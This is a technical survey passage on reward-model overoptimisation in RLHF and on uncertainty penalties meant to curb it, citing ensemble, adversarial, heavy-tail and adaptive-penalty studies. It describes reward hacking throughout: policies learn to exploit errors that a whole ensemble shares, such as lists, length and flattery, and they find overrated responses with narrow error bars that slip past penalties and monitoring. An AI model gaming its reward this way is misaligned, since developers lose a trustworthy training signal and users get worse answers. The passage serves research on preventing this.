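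*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a related penalty from the principle of pessimism. It measures how far a response's features lie from a reference point, scaled by the covariance Σ of the features that the fine-tuned starting model ordinarily produces:

√((h − v)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − v))

Here h is the response's feature vector and v is the reference. Unlike a posterior standard deviation, this distance doesn't shrink as labels accumulate, so a response with a thousand compliments stays unusual no matter how many annotators like compliments. The drawback is that an unusually good response is also far from v.

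### Errors that a whole ensemble shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for such errors in reward models trained on real preferences. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times on each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task.

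The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary validation data, with standard deviations of at most 1.2 percentage points. They disagreed much more about optimised responses, especially when the models came from different pretraining runs. Two such models chose different best-of-16 responses more than half the time on summarisation and dialogue. This supports the first premise, because optimisation produced responses on which plausible reward models disagree.

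In best-of-n summarisation with the largest models, responses chosen by a single reward model beat those from the unoptimised policy 85.3 per cent of the time. Averaging the scores of an ensemble of five reward models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3 per cent, and using five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90 per cent. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average made little further difference. The plain average was usually the best method or close to it, so most of the gain came from a better estimate of the mean reward rather than from penalising disagreement between the models.

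However, reinforcement learning also found responses that the members overrated together:

- In dialogue, about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected responses in the preference data contained lists. After training, the share was about 50 per cent for the ensemble and for three of its five members.
- Summaries doubled in length under the ensemble, and the longest passage they shared with the source also doubled. Annotators had shown only a slight preference for longer summaries and for copying.
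- Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and dropped numbers, under every member.

The preference for length resembles the flattery example, because a mild tendency in the labels becomes extreme under optimisation. The lists are harder to explain, because preferred and rejected responses contained them equally often. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves into regions where all the reward models make the same extrapolation errors. They expect other uncertainty methods to have the same problem unless those methods account for distance from the training data.

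A weight posterior might do better than an ensemble on lists, because it stays wide in directions the data do not determine, even where ensemble members agree. It would do no better on length if the annotators really prefer longer summaries. The experiment also does not settle whether a penalty on disagreement would help, because its ensemble used the plain average. If two members did not score lists higher, such a penalty could have reduced the bias towards them.

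The measured overoptimisation also depended on the judge. It was lower with a larger T5 model trained on the same preferences than with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on them. Judges trained on the same labels can share the reward model's mistakes, so they may make any penalty look more effective than it is.

### Searching for confident mistakes

Even if most overrated responses have wide error bars, an optimiser can exploit the few that don't. Suppose that 1 per cent of a policy's responses are badly overrated and that the uncertainty penalty catches 99 per cent of those. It then misses one response in 10,000. The chance that a pool contains at least one missed response is 1 per cent for 100 responses, 10 per cent for 1,000 and 71 per cent for 12,500. If that response outscores the good ones, best-of-n will return it. A penalty that works very well on random responses can therefore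 be inadequate when n is large.

Research on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network fail, gives the clearest evidence on whether uncertainty estimates survive deliberate search. The standard attack uses the gradient of the loss to move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. It repeats this up to 40 times, keeping the total change to each pixel within a fixed limit. Several papers had claimed that Bayesian networks resist these attacks or at least detect them. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) examined the code behind some of these claims and found implementation errors. The evidence of robustness disappeared once the errors were fixed.

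They then attacked networks trained with four methods, including mean-field variational inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, on standard image datasets. None withstood even simple attacks. The networks' uncertainty also failed to reveal the altered images, even though the attack was designed only to cause wrong predictions, not to keep the uncertainty low. In another test, the networks had to reject images from a different dataset, but attacks made them reject mainly images like those they were trained on. Since Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also failed, a more accurate posterior is unlikely to solve the problem.

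These results do not transfer directly to reward models. None of the four methods was a Laplace approximation. An attacker who can adjust every pixel also has much finer control than a policy that writes text, and reinforcement learning usually uses only the score, not its gradient with respect to the text. But the image attacks allowed only tiny changes, while a policy can change its responses completely. The policy also optimises the error bar directly when σ is part of its reward.

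Feature collapse may make a last-layer posterior especially easy to exploit, because a bad response with the same features as a good one gets the same high score and narrow error bar as the good one.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes a policy that, when trained on an ensemble's average score, quickly finds responses that some members score too highly but others do not. A penalty on disagreement between members would lower the scores of these responses. Training on the penalised score would instead favour responses that every member scores too highly, so evidence from unpenalised training can overstate how well the penalty will work once the policy is trained against it.

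A direct test would be to search for responses with a high reward and a narrow error bar, then have people judge how many are overrated and how natural they look. The experiments in the previous section come close because they optimise penalised rewards, but they mostly report average scores and do not count the responses that are overrated despite a narrow error bar.

Developers can also use the posterior to collect new labels, then retrain the reward model on what the search has found. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) does this with a last-layer Laplace approximation over a head of about 512 weights. The method draws a set of weights from the posterior and picks the response that scores highest under it. It compares that response with either another strong candidate or the response whose probability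 of winning is most uncertain, and a setting α between 0 and 1 balances the two criteria. In 38 runs on a two-dimensional test function, α = 0.5 needed the fewest comparisons to find the optimum. The paper also reports gains in language-model fine-tuning with a 70-million-parameter Pythia model.

New labels can correct the reward, while a penalty only avoids the places where it may be wrong. Labels are most useful where data are missing. In the flattery example, though, 10,000 comparisons leave the probability of winning with a standard deviation of only 0.004, so a rule that selects uncertain responses would never choose compliments for labelling again. The preference for strong candidates helps here because annotators also label responses whose high scores have little uncertainty, but this still fails if the annotators like flattery.

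### Heavy tails and the size of the penalty

The right size for a penalty depends on how large the reward model's errors can be. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, split the proxy reward into true quality V and an error X, and study how often X is extreme under the reference policy. They call X heavy-tailed if, for every positive t,

exp(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows

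If extreme errors become rarer more slowly than under any exponential curve, some policies provably have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

The proof constructs a policy that behaves like the reference except in a fraction c/T of cases, where it produces a response with an error above T. Suppose the error X under the reference satisfies P(X > x) = x⁻³ for x above 1, and c = 10. With T = 1,000, one response in 100 has an error above T, which raises the average error by about 15 with a divergence from the reference of 0.15 nats. With T = 1,000,000, only one response in 100,000 does. The average error still rises by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the error were Gaussian with the same standard deviation, raising its average by 15 would require a divergence of 150 nats.

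The average true quality barely changes, since almost all responses are the same as before. No value of β makes the KL penalty prevent this, and a developer who monitored the divergence would see almost no increase. Kwa and colleagues add that training may not find these policies, and that a bounded or light-tailed reward rules them out.

Their measurements suggest that current reward models have light tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with reward models of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with the larger one. Most of the distributions looked roughly Gaussian, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards, and the highest-scoring one reached 2.2, against an average of 0.3 for ordinary responses. Using it 1 per cent of the time would add about 13 nats of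 KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. A stronger search might find worse cases.

Light tails are not sufficient either. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with light-tailed errors, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit, but only if the error is independent of the quality. They give a counterexample in which the true quality, V, is a standard Gaussian. The reward model is exact when V is outside the range from −1 to 1, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2 inside it. Very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive noise. They state that the average quality of these responses tends to 0. The limit is actually 1, because responses near the top of the range need the least noise to score highly, but the conclusion holds, since further optimisation never raises average quality past 1.

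The same example shows the limits of a fixed penalty. Suppose the error bars are correct, with σ equal to 2 for mediocre responses and 0 for the others. With k = 2, the penalty lowers every mediocre score by 4. Among responses that score above 3, this raises the share whose quality is really above 3 from 3 per cent to 85 per cent. But the share falls to 46 per cent for penalised scores above 4 and to 6 per cent for those above 5. Harder optimisation selects larger noise while the penalty stays at 4, so any fixed k eventually fails. A correct posterior mean would not fail, because it would never put a mediocre response above 1.

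*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a similar failure in a simulated environment where the reward in one region was artificially inflated. An agent with a fixed penalty exploited the region, and so did an agent with no penalty. An agent whose penalty coefficient increased when it entered the region kept a stable reward. An adaptive coefficient can correct the size of the penalty only if the uncertainty estimate responds to the region, so it still depends on the first premise.

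A Gaussian posterior also assumes that large errors in any individual reward are very rare. The probability of an error of more than five standard deviations in one direction is about one in 3.5 million under a Gaussian, but about one in 600 under a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance. Uncertainty about λ alone can produce heavy tails of this kind, because averaging Gaussians of different widths makes extreme values more likely than under a single Gaussian with the same variance.

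Whether the posterior has Gaussian or heavy tails matters for the adversarial formula that Hahami and colleagues derived, −β log E[exp(−r/β)]. Under a Student's t-distribution, this expectation is infinite, so the penalised reward is minus infinity for every β. The variance penalty σ²/(2β) stays finite only because it is based on Gaussian tails. For heavy-tailed posteriors, they suggest using quantiles instead, such as the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes.

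### Good responses that the penalty discards

A larger k protects against larger errors but also rules out more good responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* criticises a 2025 method by Huang and colleagues on similar grounds. That method limits how far best-of-n can move the distribution of selected responses, which the paper argues penalises all unusual responses equally, whether or not the reward model is wrong about them. The paper proposes a rival method and does not include Huang and colleagues' method in its main comparison, but it points out that in Huang and colleagues' published results, their method rarely beat ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

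The rival method trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses to one set of mathematics problems. The network's prediction error on a new response is the uncertainty estimate. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, first at the best n and then at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
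|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

The combination beat the reward model's peak on all three tests, so the penalty did more than prevent a decline. But ignoring the reward worked even better on two of them, and nearly as well on the third. The penalty may therefore have helped mainly by favouring typical answers. In one example, it moved a correct answer in the required format from 976th place out of 1,000 to first. On these problems, typical answers were a safe choice and the reward model was poor. When the best response is unusual, such as an original story, the same penalty could do much more harm.

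Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also object to uniform pessimism. In their setting, the policy writes several responses to each prompt. Training makes a response more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. They ask how much the weights of the reward model's linear head would have to change to reverse that decision. If A is the response's lead over the average reward, h its features and h̄ the group's average features, the smallest such change has length

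Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

They multiply each response's contribution to the update by 1 − ε/Δ, so decisions that a small change would reverse count for less. They set ε from the values of Δ in each batch. Because they don't clip the multiplier at zero, a response with Δ below ε pushes the policy in the opposite direction.

This method treats responses individually, and any constant shared by all responses to a prompt cancels out. It also doesn't need the preference data, which developers often lack for other people's reward models. But because it doesn't use that data, it can't distinguish changes to the weights that the data would allow from those it would rule out. It treats all directions alike, as the identity covariance does in the length-and-facts example, where the familiar kind of response got the wider error bar. Ono and colleagues report that it gave the best results in most of their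 settings, and show that it can be combined with an ensemble.

*Pessimism's Paradox* argues that a policy trained more conservatively on fixed data is more prone to reward hacking when it later trains on its own new responses. It fits the damage with the curve aβᵇ + c, where β is the strength of the earlier conservatism and a, b and c are positive constants. It recommends choosing β by weighing this damage against the quality of the initial policy.

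A system can ask for help with uncertain cases instead of penalising them. Suppose the earlier responses, with rewards of 2 ± 0.5 and 3 ± 1.5, have correct and independent posteriors. A variance penalty with k = 1 chooses the first, for an average reward of 2, while choosing the response with the higher mean gives 3. A person who can tell which response is better would get 3.25 on average. Asking for help requires a threshold for when to ask, but it doesn't require a weight for trading reward against uncertainty, and it doesn't discard the uncertain response. Hahami and colleagues mention work in which uncertain cases go to a stronger language model. This is cheaper than asking a person, but the stronger model may share the reward model's biases.

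Reinforcement learning generates too many responses for a person to check each uncertain one. Developers could instead stop training when the average uncertainty starts to rise, much as Zhang and colleagues did in choosing a checkpoint for AdvPO. Stopping would also end training on prompts where the reward is still reliable. If the policy has moved towards overrated responses with narrow error bars, the average uncertainty will not rise and training will continue.
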